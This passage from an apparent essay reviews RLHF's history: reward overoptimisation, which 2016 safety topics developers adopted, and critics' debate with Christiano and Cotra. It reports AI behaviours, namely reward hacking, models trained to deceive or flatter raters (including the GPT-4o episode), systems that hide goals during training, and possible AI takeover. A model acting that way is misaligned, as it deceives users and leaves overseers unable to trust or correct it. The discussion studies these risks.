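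Later work showed that the problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on comparisons. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and the formula from reinforcement learning fitted it well. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined how the damage depends on the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had given no formula. Safety researchers had predicted this failure in 2016, and a decade later developers still had no agreed rule for how much feedback is enough to avoid it.

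### The topics that didn't become ChatGPT

A fairer test of safety researchers' foresight includes everything they proposed at the time, not just RLHF, which is an obvious example to choose because it succeeded. Amodei and colleagues listed five research topics in 2016 and Taylor and colleagues listed eight, which makes eleven after combining two pairs that overlap closely. The last column is a judgement based on how developers have described their training and testing, because surveys of what they adopted are hard to find.

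| What the topic asks | Name in 2016 | In chatbot development by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How can a system learn from a few expensive judgements? | Scalable oversight | Standard: reward models |
| How can it imitate people doing difficult work? | Robust human imitation | Standard in a basic form: supervised fine-tuning |
| How can it help an overseer judge its work? | Informed oversight | Partial: models that criticise or judge answers |
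| How can designers stop it from gaming its reward? | Reward hacking | Partial: drift penalties, new comparisons |
| How can it pursue a goal without trying too hard? | Mild optimisation | Partial: limits on training |
| How can it recognise situations its training didn't cover? | Distributional shift; inductive ambiguity identification | Partial: tests with unusual or hostile requests |
| How can it avoid damage its goal doesn't mention? | Side effects; impact measures | No standard method |
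| How can it try new actions without disaster? | Safe exploration | No standard method |
| How can it pursue goals in the world, not just in its sensor readings? | Generalisable environmental goals | No standard method |
| How can it learn concepts that exclude strange borderline cases? | Conservative concepts | No standard method |
| How can it lack any motive to deceive its operators or compete for resources? | Averting instrumental incentives | No standard method |

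Both topics that became standard made chatbots more useful immediately, and developers would have trained models to imitate human examples even without a safety agenda. Most of the topics with no standard method concern systems that act in the world or might work against their operators. Work on them does little for a customer who wants help with an email. This is what one would expect if companies adopted only what was profitable, and it makes RLHF weaker evidence of the community's foresight. If a group proposes eleven topics, there is a good chance that at least one will be profitable.

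The community does worse on this test than Christiano. He had chosen training on human approval by 2014 and built much of his work around it, so his choice was not picked out of a list in hindsight. But the agendas were not predictions of what companies would adopt, and a topic that companies have ignored may still prove important. Taylor and colleagues said that the guarantees they wanted might seem extreme for ordinary machine learning.

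### Critics who share the worry

Some of the sharpest criticism of RLHF came from people who fear advanced AI as much as the method's inventors do. Some critics argue that RLHF hides problems, because raters can penalise only what looks bad to them. Training then removes the visible faults and leaves any that look fine. Researchers lose evidence they need to study, and companies may believe their models are safe when they aren't. Wen and colleagues made a similar point about developers, who usually catch a bad model by reading a few of its answers. If training has made the wrong answers convincing, developers can be fooled too.

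Christiano replied in 2023 that researchers who want to see how a model behaves without RLHF can still train one that way. He added that they can also deliberately train a model with weak overseers and have stronger ones check the result to expose hidden faults. He doubted that withholding RLHF would force anyone to find a deeper fix, because companies would first try many cruder ones.

Wen's experiment is close to the one he had in mind. Its evaluators were hurried, and experts working without a time limit had already settled the answers. The experiment's faults don't count against its design, and Chandna and colleagues could find them because the code was public. The GPT-4o episode partly supports both sides. OpenAI's tests didn't catch the flattery, as the critics would expect, but the company withdrew the update within days of its release.

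The other charge is that RLHF was never a solution to the hard problems. Alexander, who credited effective altruists with RLHF in 2023, argued in an essay at Astral Codex Ten that it doesn't work very well, that the results are sometimes bad when it does work, and that AI systems will at some point be able to skip it. He noted that OpenAI had put some of the world's best people on the task, yet ChatGPT still failed in ways no human would, for instance when a user made a forbidden request in internet baby talk.

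Other critics argued that the method teaches a system to do whatever makes a person press "approve", including deceiving that person. Another safety researcher, who writes as davidad, distinguished two claims that people were confusing, arguing that plain RLHF, as OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, would not be enough to make advanced AI safe, but could still be a useful part of a method that would be.

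Christiano agreed with much of this. He wrote that simple versions of the approach might prove "totally unworkable", a view he said he had held since 2015. He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on safety. He conceded that if the whole approach of training on human evaluations was doomed, that would be a powerful argument against his work, since most of its benefits wouldn't be real.

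He didn't think the critics had shown that RLHF was doomed. The problems they described mostly arise when systems surpass human ability, and it isn't clear by how much. He thought existing arguments could make it plausible that a system would behave well in training while hiding other goals, but couldn't justify putting the probability at 90% rather than 50%. He also thought people could improve RLHF a good deal, for instance by giving raters AI assistants.

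Cotra described the motives of the people who did the work in a reply to a reader in 2022, months before ChatGPT. The reader had asked why people worried about safety worked on RLHF at all, given that Cotra expected training on human feedback alone to end with AI systems taking control. She answered that many of those who had worked on it, including Christiano, agreed with her about that, and gave three reasons for their work:

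- Human feedback was better than fully automatic rewards, such as points for winning games, and they wanted to move the companies' culture away from those.
- Debate and similar schemes needed working human feedback as a foundation.
- Researchers needed a realistic baseline, to tell whether a cleverer method was any better.

Only the prediction that RLHF would serve as a research baseline has held up without complications. Sharma, Wen and Gao all studied it as the standard method. RLHF was also meant to be a foundation for other schemes, but it was ready long before they were, as Christiano acknowledged when discussing model size. Company culture did shift towards human feedback, but since 2025 developers such as DeepSeek have gone back to automatic rewards for mathematics and code.

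Cotra's reasons don't depend on RLHF being safe. She thought people focused on safety shouldn't spend too much more time refining pure human feedback, and reported that most of the alignment practitioners she had talked to agreed.
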